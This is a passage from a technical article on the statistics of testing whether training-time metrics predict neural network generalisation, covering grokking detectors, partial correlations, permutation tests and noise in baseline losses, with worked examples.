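However, Wilson and colleagues set $\lambda$ from the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This choice helps to determine where the metric reaches its minimum. Suppose the weight matrix changes only in overall size, and at some epoch it is $s$ times as large as it was at the best epoch. With their $\lambda$, the metric is then

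$$F = \frac{s^2}{2} - \log s + \text{constant}$$

which is lowest at $s = 1$, the best epoch. Without the constant, the values at $s$ = 0.8, 1 and 1.25 are 0.54, 0.50 and 0.56. If the weights steadily shrink or steadily grow, the metric will fall until the best epoch and rise afterwards, just as the test loss does. Real weight matrices also change shape, so this doesn't account for everything. But when Wilson and colleagues recalculated $\lambda$ from the current weights at each epoch, the correlation for the image networks was very poor. A fair test would take $\lambda$ from one set of runs and apply it unchanged to others, with the validation loss as a control.

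For language models, both ways of setting $\lambda$ worked. But the metric and the test loss both fell during training, so their correlation may only reflect that shared trend. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), which examines fine-tuning of pretrained networks, handles such trends well. It calculates one correlation per run and averages over runs, so it never counts neighbouring checkpoints as independent evidence. It then repeats the calculation after removing a linear, quadratic or logarithmic trend over epochs from both curves.

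### Grokking

Some networks fit their training data early but start to generalise only much later, which researchers call grokking. They usually study it on small arithmetic problems, such as multiplying two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 97. The average training loss is close to zero both before and after the network starts to generalise, so it is a poor guide to when that will happen. A metric that predicts grokking does better here than the average training loss, but the validation loss might predict it too.

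Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposed a detector based on the activations just before the final layer. It uses labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. The centre of a class is the average activation for its examples, and

$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between class centres}}{\text{mean squared distance of examples from their own centre}}$$

If these distances are 16 and 8, the ratio is 2. If the centres then move apart and the classes tighten, so that the distances become 20 and 4, the ratio rises to 5.

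The detector raises a flag when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, where a step is one update of the weights. Golwala counts a network as having grokked at the first check, made every 100 steps, at which its validation accuracy exceeds 95 per cent. The lead time is then

$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{grok}} - t_{\text{flag}}$$

In eight multiplication runs with different seeds, the flag came 500 to 1,300 steps before grokking, or 950 on average. The flag from a similar rule based on the weight norm always came after grokking, by 450 steps on average.

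A metric can raise a flag before validation accuracy reaches 95 per cent but after it has started to rise. In another five runs, Golwala measured validation accuracy 200 steps after the flag and found 7, 32, 35, 37 and 99 per cent, when guessing would give about 1 per cent. So a rule that raised a flag as soon as validation accuracy passed 10 per cent would also have had a lead. In three of these runs, that lead would have been at least 500, 600 and 1,000 steps, compared with 700, 800 and 1,200 for ILDR.

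Validation loss might give an even earlier warning, because it can improve while accuracy stays flat. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.001 to 0.2 while a wrong answer has 0.5, the network is still wrong, but its loss on that example has fallen from 6.9 to 1.6. Golwala doesn't compare ILDR with validation loss, so it's unclear from these experiments whether ILDR adds anything to it. The comparison would be easy, since ILDR already needs labelled validation examples, but it would have to allow for computing time. One ILDR calculation took about as long as 41 training steps, so checking every 100 steps from step 3,000 until the average step at which ILDR gives its warning would take as long as roughly 500 training steps, about half the average lead.

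The step at which the detector takes its reference value also matters. When the training set contained 40 or 50 per cent of all possible examples, the networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and ILDR gave no lead. Golwala attributes this to the activations reorganising and the network generalising at nearly the same time when data are plentiful. That may be true, but the detector had to wait until step 3,000, so its lead in these runs could not have exceeded 100 steps.

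Long leads can also be misleading. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measured how much a network's weights differ depending on which of two batches of data it learns from first. On a task of turning commands into sequences of actions, this signal rose before grokking in all 11 runs where Xu could measure a lead, and the lead was longest in the slowest runs. But a signal that appeared at step 500 in every run would also have longer leads in slower runs. It would lead by 1,200 steps in a run that grokked at step 1,700 and by 114,500 in one that grokked at step 115,000, which is about the range of grokking times on this task. A more informative test is whether runs with early flags also grok early. For Golwala's eight runs, the published steps give a correlation of 0.85 between the times of the flag and of grokking. For the five later runs, it is 0.57.

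A detector also needs testing on runs that never grok, because one that raises flags too easily can still have a long lead time. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested theirs on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that didn't. At their chosen threshold, it detected 4 of the 5, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but raised false alarms in 6 of the 12. A looser threshold detected all 5 and lengthened the lead to 1,774 steps, but raised false alarms in 11 of the 12. On another set of seeds, the chosen threshold detected none of the grokking runs.

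Wang and colleagues' detector also shows that individual training losses can contain a signal during grokking even when their average is flat. The detector takes the log-probability of the right answer for each of 100 training examples, which is the negative of the training loss on that example, and measures how badly a simple linear model reproduces recent changes in the distribution of these values. A strict baseline for grokking would therefore include the spread of the individual losses as well as their average.

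Similar claims exist for large language models, where the choice of examples can create part of the pattern. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each piece of text through only a few of its sub-networks. On matched groups of examples, the training loss levelled off before benchmark accuracy rose, and meanwhile different examples began to take more similar routes through the model. But they counted a training example as memorised only once its loss had settled near its value at the final checkpoint, and they concentrated on benchmark questions that the model was consistently answering correctly by the end. These choices make a flat loss followed by rising accuracy more likely, and a developer could not make them while the model was still training.

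### Which checkpoints to compare across runs

Runs can be compared at the same epoch, the same number of updates or the same training loss. With 50,000 training images, a run that uses batches of 100 has made 10,000 updates by epoch 20, while a run that uses batches of 500 has made 2,000. If the metric grows with every update, as the weight norm often does, its values at the same epoch will reflect the batch size.

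Comparing runs at the same step solves that problem but doesn't account for different learning rates. In Xu's experiments, a hundredfold change in learning rate moved grokking from about step 1,700 to about step 115,000. At step 5,000, the fastest networks had long since generalised and the slowest had barely begun, so almost any quantity that changes during training would have separated them.

Comparing runs at the same training loss, as Jiang and colleagues did, removes differences in how closely the runs fit their training data. Final training loss then hardly varies, so there is no point in controlling for it. The baseline should include the number of steps each run took to reach that loss, because this varies and runs that learn faster may generalise better. Runs that never reach the chosen loss drop out of the comparison, which can exclude the hyperparameters that a developer most needs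 to identify. The method fails in grokking, because a network that has only memorised its data can have the same training loss as one that generalises.

| Runs compared at the same | What can still differ | What to add to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | Number of updates, if batch sizes or datasets differ | Number of updates |
| Step | Amount of data seen, and progress if learning rates differ | Training loss, batch size and learning rate |
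| Training loss | Time taken to reach that loss | Steps taken to reach it |

If all the runs have the same batch size and dataset, epochs and steps are interchangeable. Otherwise, reporting the result in more than one way is sensible. A correlation that appears at equal epochs and disappears at equal loss probably reflects how far each run has progressed.

### Picking the best epoch afterwards

A researcher with 20 checkpoints per run can calculate 20 correlations and report the largest. Suppose the metric is useless and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

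$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so the tests are not independent and the true false-positive rate is lower. If the 20 epochs are equivalent to 5 independent tests, it is 23 per cent, still more than four times the nominal rate.

Choosing the best epoch also exaggerates the size of the effect. With 30 runs and a true correlation of zero, the largest of 20 independent correlations will be about 0.35 on average. Choosing the best layer as well adds more correlations to pick from. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) does this when it reports each metric's highest and lowest correlation across layers.

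The simplest remedy is to fix the epoch before looking at the target. Researchers can base it on the intended use, for example epoch 3 if that is when successive halving discards two thirds of the runs. They can also choose it using a few pilot runs and leave those runs out of the analysis. Golwala chose the detection thresholds this way, using a single seed.

If there is no natural epoch to choose, researchers can test every epoch and correct for picking the best one. For a raw correlation, they shuffle the final test losses among the runs, recalculate the correlation at all 20 epochs and record the largest. They repeat this 1,000 times and check whether the real maximum exceeds at least 950 of the shuffled maxima. Each run keeps its own sequence of metric values, so the procedure allows for the similarity between neighbouring epochs. To test whether the metric predicts anything beyond the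 baseline, researchers commonly shuffle only the part of the test loss that the baseline leaves unexplained, because shuffling the whole loss would also break its link with the baseline.

The most informative option is to report the whole curve, keeping the target fixed and updating the baseline at every epoch. A metric that improves on the latest validation loss only from epoch 3 to epoch 8 could still save a developer a lot of computation. One that helps at epoch 37 but not at 36 or 38 has probably helped by chance.

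## Calculating a partial correlation

A partial correlation tests whether the metric and the target are still related after accounting for the baseline. Once researchers have chosen the baseline and the epochs, they can calculate it with two regressions and one ordinary correlation, using a table with one row per run.

### Regressing out the loss

Let $M$ be the metric, $Y$ the target and $L$ the baseline loss. We first fit a straight line that predicts $Y$ from $L$ across the runs, and subtract its predictions from the actual values of $Y$. The differences, called residuals, show how much higher or lower each run's target is than the line predicts from its loss. We then do the same for $M$. The partial correlation is Pearson's correlation between the two sets of residuals.

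This example calculates the partial correlation for four runs, with training loss $L$ as the baseline and test loss as the target. The best-fitting lines are $0.4 + L$ for the test loss and $20L$ for the metric.

| Run | Training loss | Test loss | Predicted test loss | Test loss residual | Metric | Predicted metric | Metric residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.50 | +0.02 | 2.5 | 2 | +0.5 |
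| 2 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 4.5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 3.5 | 6 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.80 | +0.02 | 9.5 | 8 | +1.5 |

The raw correlation between the metric and test loss is 0.88, and the correlation between their residuals is 0.67. Run 3 shows how residuals differ from raw values. Its metric is higher than run 1's but much lower than its training loss predicts, and its test loss is also lower than predicted.

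With a single baseline, the three raw correlations are enough to calculate the same number:

$$r_{MY\cdot L} = \frac{r_{MY} - r_{ML}\,r_{LY}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ML}^2)(1-r_{LY}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{ML}\,r_{LY}$ is the raw correlation that the metric and the target would have if only the loss linked them. The numerator is their actual raw correlation minus this product, and the denominator adjusts for how much variation remains in each quantity after accounting for the loss.

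When there are several baselines, both regressions have to include all of them, because controlling for only some can give a very different answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether language models that write differently also make different mistakes. Across 703 pairs of models, they correlated the difference in writing with how often both models gave the same wrong answer. The partial correlation was −0.037 when they controlled for the difference between the two models' accuracies, and −0.148 when they also controlled for the pair's average accuracy.

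A baseline can also be a category. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) controls for the choice of dataset by giving the regression one column per dataset, with a 1 for observations from that dataset and a 0 for the rest. The regression then predicts each dataset's average, so each residual is the difference between an observation and the average of its own dataset.

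### A weaker correlation that adds more

Suppose a researcher has 40 independent runs and a baseline loss whose correlation with the test loss is 0.90. Metric A has a correlation of 0.85 with the test loss, and metric B only 0.60. But metric A also follows the baseline loss closely, with a correlation of 0.92, while metric B's correlation with it is 0.40. For metric A,

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.92 \times 0.90}{\sqrt{(1-0.92^2)(1-0.90^2)}} = \frac{0.022}{0.171} = 0.13$$

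The same calculation for metric B gives 0.24 divided by 0.40, or 0.60.

| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation with test loss | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with baseline loss | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Raw correlation expected from the baseline loss alone | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Partial correlation | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 95 per cent interval | −0.19 to 0.43 | 0.35 to 0.77 |
| $R^2$ with baseline loss alone | 0.810 | 0.810 |
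| $R^2$ with baseline loss and metric | 0.813 | 0.879 |

Metric A would look better in a paper that reported only raw correlations, but the baseline loss accounts for almost all of its correlation. Even the remaining 0.13 might come from noise in the measured loss.

The partial correlation can also have the opposite sign from the raw one. If metric B's raw correlation with test loss were 0.20 instead of 0.60, its partial correlation would be −0.40. Higher values of the metric would go with higher test loss overall, but with lower test loss among runs with the same baseline loss.

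A partial correlation describes only the part of the metric that the baseline doesn't predict, which may be small. For metric A, that part is 15 per cent of the variance. Tieman and Markou found something similar with a measure of how much two models' texts differ in meaning. Its partial correlation with shared mistakes was −0.019 when they controlled for accuracy, and 0.160 when they also controlled for their main measure, which is based on how well one text helps to compress another. With both controls, only about 37 per cent of the variance in the meaning measure's ranks remained, so they don't interpret the positive value as a property of differences in meaning as a whole.

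### How much the metric adds to predictions

$R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that a regression accounts for. When the metric joins a regression that already contains the baseline,

$$R^2_{L,M} = R^2_{L} + (1 - R^2_{L})\,r_{MY\cdot L}^2$$

In the example, the baseline loss leaves 19 per cent of the variance in test loss unexplained. Metric B accounts for 36 per cent of that remainder, which raises $R^2$ by 0.069 and reduces the typical prediction error by about 20 per cent. Metric A accounts for less than 2 per cent of the remainder and reduces the typical error by less than 1 per cent.

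$R^2$ never falls when a regression gains another variable, even a useless one. With $n$ runs and $k$ baselines, a column of random numbers raises it on average by

$$\frac{1-R^2_L}{n-k-1} = \frac{0.19}{38} = 0.005$$

Metric A's increase of 0.003 is smaller than that.

The formula for $R^2$ also shows why a high partial correlation can make little practical difference. If the baseline loss had a correlation of 0.99 with the test loss, a metric with a partial correlation of 0.60 would raise $R^2$ by only 0.007. It helps to report both the partial correlation and the increase in $R^2$. Some studies instead report a semipartial correlation, which removes the baseline from the metric but not from the target. Its square is the increase in $R^2$. The semipartial correlation is never further from zero than the partial correlation (for metrics A and B it is 0.06 and 0.26), so comparing one study's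 partial correlation with another's semipartial correlation would be misleading.

With enough data, a partial correlation can be statistically significant and still useless for decisions. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, used 9,000 test questions in 15 African languages to look for signs that a small language model should pass a question to a larger one. The effective rank of the activations predicted how much the larger model would raise the probability of the right answer, after controls for the small model's confidence and two features of the text. But no signal tested, including effective rank, made using the larger model selectively better than always using it. With 9,000 independent observations, a partial correlation of 0.03 would be statistically significant but account for less than 0.1 per cent of the remaining variance.

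### The confidence interval

Sample correlations near 1 or −1 have a skewed distribution, so researchers usually calculate the interval on a different scale. Fisher's transformation is

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-k-3}}$$

With 40 runs and one baseline, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{36}$, or 0.167. Metric A's $z$ is 0.13, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.20 to 0.46, which converts back to correlations from −0.19 to 0.43. The runs therefore don't show that metric A adds anything, though a moderate contribution is still possible.

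Extra baselines widen the interval only slightly when there are many runs. Controlling for ten baselines instead of one would raise the standard error from 0.167 to 0.192. The number of runs matters much more. With 10 runs, metric B's interval would range from −0.11 to 0.90. An experiment needs about 86 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3, and about 470 to have the same chance of detecting one as small as metric A's.

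If the runs come from several datasets, calculating a partial correlation for each dataset and averaging the results is safer than pooling all the runs, because differences between the datasets can distort the pooled result. Ogunade did this by language, averaging the $z$ values with weights of $n-k-3$. In that study, pooling the languages had inflated the correlation nearly fivefold for another internal metric, which measures how widely the directions of the activations vary. To illustrate the averaging, suppose 20 runs on one dataset give a partial correlation of 0.5 and 40 runs on another give 0.2. With one baseline, the weights are 16 and 36, and the combined estimate is 0.30, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.52. This assumes that the true partial correlation is the same on both datasets.

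A paired bootstrap is a better way to compare two metrics than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, because both metrics come from the same runs. Each repetition draws 40 runs at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, calculates both partial correlations and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the recorded differences gives an interval for the difference between the two partial correlations.

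### Why seeds and checkpoints don't count separately

The $n$ in the standard error is the number of independent observations, which can be far smaller than the number of rows in the table. Suppose the researcher saves 25 checkpoints from each of the 40 runs and treats them as 1,000 independent observations. If metric A's partial correlation is still 0.13, its interval shrinks to between 0.07 and 0.19, and the metric appears to add information. But most of the extra rows repeat information from neighbouring checkpoints, because a run with an unusually high metric and an unusually high test loss at epoch 50 probably has both at epoch 51 too.

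Runs that differ only in their random seed have a milder version of the problem, because they share all their hyperparameters. Suppose the 40 runs consist of 8 hyperparameter settings with 5 seeds each. If the seeds made no difference, there would effectively be only 8 observations, and metric B's interval would run from −0.28 to 0.93.

Usually the seeds make some difference. The simplest case is the average of some quantity over $S$ settings with $m$ seeds each. If the variance between settings is $\sigma_a^2$ and the variance between seeds is $\sigma_e^2$, the variance of the average is

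$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Sm}$$

If 80 per cent of the variance is between settings, the 40 runs give an average about as precise as 10 independent runs would. Training more seeds per setting reduces only the error that comes from variation between seeds, so the researcher needs more settings. But if the claim is about seeds, such as that the metric identifies which seed generalises best at a fixed setting, then seeds are the right observations, and the researcher has to compare runs within each setting.

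The usual remedy is to resample whole groups in the bootstrap. The researcher draws settings with all their seeds, or runs with all their checkpoints, and repeats both regressions on the resulting table. Tieman and Markou's 703 pairs came from only 38 models, so they resampled models instead of pairs. When they tested this method in 300 simulations with no true association, their 95 per cent intervals wrongly excluded zero in 3 per cent of them, so the method was, if anything, slightly cautious.

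*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* found that the sign of the partial correlation between a given pair of unfamiliar test sets often changed from one model to another. The changes could reflect real differences between the models, but each model's correlations came from the checkpoints of three fine-tuning runs, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

Another option is to compute one correlation per run and count the runs in which it is positive, as *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* does. Its metric measures how much the distribution of gradients across the weights differs between individual training examples. The metric correlated positively with the gap between training and validation accuracy in all 90 fine-tuning runs on language tasks, and the correlation stayed positive in 89 of them after removing the linear trend over time. Removing that trend amounts to computing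 a partial correlation with training time as the baseline. The result rules out a steady drift as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the metric adds any information beyond the training loss.

### Test loss and the gap as targets

A short proof shows why a linear control for training loss leaves the same residuals whether the target is the test loss or the generalisation gap. Write $e(\cdot)$ for the residuals after a regression on a constant and the training loss $L$. The fitted values in such a regression are a linear function of the target, so the residuals of a difference are the difference of the residuals:

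$$e(Y - L) = e(Y) - e(L)$$

The training loss predicts itself perfectly, so $e(L) = 0$ and $e(Y-L) = e(Y)$. This means that the generalisation gap, $Y - L$, has the same residuals as the test loss, $Y$. The metric's residuals don't depend on the target, so both targets give the same partial correlation and the same interval. The proof also holds when the regression contains additional baselines.

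In the table of four runs, the gaps are 0.42, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.42. The metric's raw correlation is 0.37 with the gap and 0.88 with the test loss, but its partial correlation with each is 0.67. Adding the metric raises $R^2$ by 0.014 for the test loss and by 0.44 for the gap, because the training loss already accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in test loss and none of the variance in the gap. Reporting only the increase for the gap can make the metric look much more useful, even though the squared prediction error falls by the same amount in both cases.

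The proof fails if the baseline contains only the validation loss or the logarithm of the training loss, or if the researcher converts all the variables to ranks. In the four runs, training loss and test loss have identical ranks, so the rank residuals of the test loss are all zero and its partial correlation is undefined. The rank partial correlation for the gap is exactly 0.

The proof also fails for accuracy, because training accuracy is not a linear function of training loss. Adding training accuracy to the baseline restores the equality, except that the sign is reversed because a higher test accuracy means a smaller gap. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* explains how a network's loss can change without its accuracy changing when it becomes more confident. Suppose a two-class network is right on 99 per cent of training examples and 90 per cent of test examples, and the scores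 it gives the two classes always differ by 1. Doubling every score changes none of its answers, so the accuracy gap stays at 9 percentage points. But the gap in cross-entropy doubles from 0.09 to 0.18, because more confident mistakes add more to the loss and the test set has a higher proportion of mistakes.

### Using ranks

Pearson's version removes only a straight-line relationship. If test loss rises steeply at low values of the baseline loss and levels off at high values, part of that curve stays in the residuals, and a metric that follows the same curve will appear to add information. The partial Spearman correlation reduces this problem by replacing every quantity with its rank before the regressions. In the notation of Tieman and Markou's appendix,

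$$\rho_{MY\cdot L} = r\big\{(I-P)\,R(M),\; (I-P)\,R(Y)\big\}$$

$R(M)$ and $R(Y)$ are the ranks of the metric and the target, with ties sharing their average rank. $P$ turns a set of ranks into its fitted values from a regression on a constant and the ranks of the baselines, so $I-P$ gives the residuals. With one baseline, the result is the same as putting three ordinary Spearman coefficients into the formula for a Pearson partial correlation. Ranking has to come before the regression, because calculating residuals from the raw values and then ranking them measures something different. In the four runs, that gives 0.71, whereas ranking first leaves the correlation undefined.

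The form of the control can change the conclusion. For Tieman and Markou's main measure, controlling for accuracy with a straight line gave a partial correlation of −0.026, adding a squared term gave −0.110 and using ranks gave −0.143. They prefer ranks because the relationship between accuracy and the outcome was curved, but they point out that ranks can leave some confounding when the true relationship is additive in the raw values. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* fitted a flexible curve instead and found that straight lines gave much the same results. Reporting both the linear and rank versions lets readers see whether a study's conclusion depends on the choice.

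Partial Kendall uses the one-baseline formula with Kendall coefficients:

$$\tau_{MY\cdot L} = \frac{\tau_{MY} - \tau_{ML}\,\tau_{LY}}{\sqrt{(1-\tau_{ML}^2)(1-\tau_{LY}^2)}}$$

If the correlation is 0.5 between metric and target, 0.6 between metric and loss, and 0.7 between loss and target, the partial correlation between metric and target, controlling for loss, is 0.14. Partial Kendall values are often closer to zero than partial Spearman values from the same runs. For one group of digit classifiers, *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) reports a partial Kendall value of 0.42 and a partial Spearman value of 0.63.

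More seriously, partial Kendall can be well above zero for a metric that adds no information beyond the loss. Suppose the loss, the metric and the target all follow a normal distribution, the loss has a Pearson correlation of 0.9 with each of the other two, and nothing else links the metric to the target. Pearson's partial correlation is then exactly zero and partial Spearman is about 0.01, but partial Kendall is 0.19. Partial Spearman is therefore safer for judging whether a metric adds information.

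### Permutation tests

A permutation test avoids relying on Fisher's approximation, which is less exact for ranks and for small numbers of runs. Shuffle the target's residuals among the runs and add them back to the predictions, which gives an artificial target with no link to the metric except through the loss. Then recalculate the partial correlation from the beginning, including both regressions. After $B$ shuffles, of which $b$ give a partial correlation at least as far from zero as the real one, the p-value is

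$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. For metric A, about 43 per cent of the shuffles would match or exceed the real value. For metric B, most likely none of the 9,999 shuffles would, which gives a p-value of 0.0001.

This version of the test also works for partial Kendall, because the artificial targets reproduce the bias that comes from the loss. But shuffling individual residuals assumes the runs are independent. With five seeds per setting, the residuals have to be shuffled in blocks of five, so that seeds from the same setting stay together.

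A researcher who chose the layer by looking at the results has to repeat that selection for each shuffle, as with the choice of epoch. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a few metrics, each taken at its best layer, had raw correlations above 0.5 with performance, but even a random baseline reached 0.4.

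## When an adjusted correlation still misleads

A partial correlation can pass a permutation test even when the metric measures only what the loss measures. The regressions remove only what the recorded loss predicts, and the recorded loss is an imperfect measure of how well a network has learned.

### Noise in the baseline

Suppose every run has an underlying quality that nobody can observe directly. The metric, the baseline loss and the target are three noisy readings of it, scored so that higher is better. Their correlations with the underlying quality are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. If the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the others, the correlation between two readings is the product of their correlations with the quality:

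$$r_{MY} = 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855 \qquad r_{ML} = 0.90 \times 0.90 = 0.81 \qquad r_{LY} = 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$$

Putting these into the usual formula gives

$$r_{MY\cdot L} = \frac{0.855 - 0.81 \times 0.855}{\sqrt{(1-0.81^2)(1-0.855^2)}} = \frac{0.162}{0.304} = 0.53$$

So the partial correlation is 0.53, although the metric measures nothing distinct. If the loss were a less noisy measure of the quality, correlating with it at 0.99, $r_{ML}$ would be 0.891, $r_{LY}$ would be 0.9405, and the partial correlation would fall to 0.017/0.154, or 0.11.

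For correlations $a$, $b$ and $c$ of the metric, the loss and the target with the underlying quality, the general result is

$$r_{MY\cdot L} = \frac{ac\,(1-b^2)}{\sqrt{(1-a^2b^2)(1-b^2c^2)}}$$

The term $1-b^2$ is the share of the variance in the loss that is noise, which is 19 per cent in the first case and 2 per cent in the second. The partial correlation is zero only when this share is zero. "Noise" here means anything that changes the loss without changing the metric or the target. It can come from a small validation set, or from dropout, because the training loss is then computed with some of the network's units switched off.

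Psychologists and epidemiologists have known for decades that controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder can leave a spurious correlation. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. Only 40 per cent of the variance in those ratings reflected the true temperature. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a spurious partial correlation 92 per cent of the time.

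More runs make the mistake more likely, because they give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. In the first example above, a test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly find a significant contribution from the metric about 31 per cent of the time with 10 runs and 95 per cent of the time with 40. Even with the cleaner loss, the rate would rise from about 10 per cent with 40 runs to 94 per cent with 1,000.

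### A second reading or a separate property

In this example, adding the metric to the loss raises the share of the target's variance explained from 73 to 81 per cent and reduces the typical prediction error by about 15 per cent. But a second, equally noisy measurement of the loss would have produced exactly the same improvement, so the result is not evidence that the metric captures a separate property of the network, such as the flatness of its solution or the geometry of its activations. A developer can still reasonably use the metric to improve predictions if it takes less compute than measuring the loss on more data.

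The improvement in Naik and colleagues' forecasts is similarly useful whether their gradient and weight signals measure something new or just measure training progress with less noise.

Controlling for the metric instead of the loss leaves a partial correlation of 0.53 between the loss and the target. A researcher could therefore report that the metric and the loss each predict the target independently of the other, and conclude that they measure different things. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often this argument fails when both measures are noisy measurements of the same quantity. If 80 per cent of each measure's variance comes from that quantity, and the quantity has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the argument gives the wrong answer more than 65 per cent of the time with 300 observations.

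They also found the problem in real data. Among 604 adults who had completed two personality questionnaires, ordinary regressions suggested that each questionnaire's version of the same trait helped predict many kinds of behaviour independently of the other version. For the three traits that psychologists regard as identical in the two questionnaires, these separate contributions almost disappeared in a model that allowed for measurement noise.

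A related mistake is to put the metric and the loss into one regression, find that only the metric is significant, and conclude that it predicts better. Even when the two are equally good predictors, one can fall just short of significance while the other just exceeds it. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the false-positive rate of this argument typically peaks at 50 to 65 per cent. The researcher needs to test the difference between the two contributions directly.

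### Making the loss less noisy

The simplest remedy is to measure the loss better. For the training loss, that means fixing the weights, switching dropout off and averaging over many batches, instead of taking the value from the last batch. For the validation loss, it means using more examples. If the readings have independent noise, averaging them reduces the false partial correlation like this:

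| Readings averaged | Correlation of the average with the underlying quality | Partial correlation of metric and target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.946 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.12 |

Enlarging the validation set reduces the noise slowly, so doubling it does not solve the problem. How much the noise matters to begin with depends on how much the runs' true losses differ. Suppose the loss on individual validation images has a standard deviation of 1, and the runs' true losses have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 1,000 images, about 71 per cent of the variance in measured loss reflects true differences between runs, and with 10,000 images about 96 per cent does. The real percentages will be somewhat higher if every run uses the same images, because an unusually hard set raises all the losses together.

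Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, proved for the model in this example that a less noisy control always brings the false partial correlation closer to zero. Westfall and Yarkoni's results had seemed to suggest otherwise, because their false-positive rates were highest when the measurements were moderately reliable. Zoh and colleagues traced this to an assumption that the predictor and the control are equally noisy. Under that assumption, making the control less noisy also makes the predictor less noisy, and a less noisy predictor is more likely to show a spurious link. If the metric is fixed, a researcher can therefore use spare computing time to measure the loss more precisely without risking a larger false correlation. Zoh and colleagues also suggest that improving the measurement of the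 control may sometimes help more than improving the measurement of the variable of interest.

Using several baselines also helps, because the training loss, the validation loss and the losses at neighbouring checkpoints don't share all their noise. If the partial correlation keeps falling as the researcher adds baselines, noise in the loss probably caused part of it.

Researchers can also estimate the reliability of the loss, meaning the share of its variance that isn't noise, and correct for it. They split the validation set in half, calculate each run's loss on both halves, and find the correlation $h$ between the two across runs. The reliability of the loss on the full set is then

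$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

If $h$ is 0.68, $\rho$ is 0.81. The corrected partial correlation is

$$\frac{\rho\, r_{MY} - r_{ML}\,r_{LY}}{\sqrt{(\rho - r_{ML}^2)(\rho - r_{LY}^2)}}$$

With the correlations from the first example and $\rho = 0.81$, the numerator is zero, as it should be. The formula assumes that the noise in the loss is independent of the metric and the target, so it won't work properly if the metric is computed from the same validation images. Splitting the validation set misses any noise that affects both halves, including the effect of leaving dropout on. Comparing runs with different seeds can't replace splitting, because those runs really differ in quality.

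When the reliability has no good estimate, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of assumed values. In the example, the partial correlation is 0.53 if the loss has no noise, 0.47 if its reliability is 0.95, 0.38 at 0.90, 0.23 at 0.85 and zero at 0.81. The reader can then judge which reliability is plausible. For one personality trait, both questionnaires contributed to predicting drug use only if their reliability was at least 0.92, but the reliabilities estimated from the questionnaires were 0.73 and 0.79.

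### Curved relationships

Even when the loss is measured perfectly, controlling for it can leave a false partial correlation if the control has the wrong functional form. The example in the table has 16 runs, four at each of four training losses. The four runs at each training loss cover every combination of the two test losses and two metric values shown.

| Training loss | Test loss | Metric | Average test loss residual | Average metric residual |
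|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 or 0.52 | 8 or 12 | −0.04 | −4 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 or 0.62 | 18 or 22 | +0.02 | +2 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 or 0.72 | 28 or 32 | +0.04 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 or 0.82 | 38 or 42 | −0.02 | −2 |

Among runs with the same training loss, the metric has no relationship with the test loss. But both rise by a fixed amount each time the training loss doubles, so a linear control leaves the same curve in both sets of residuals, and the partial correlation is 0.71. Here is what other controls would give:

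| Control | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.71 |
| Training loss and its square | 0.15 |
| Logarithm of training loss | 0 |
| Ranks of all three variables | 0 |
| Separate average for each level of training loss | 0 |

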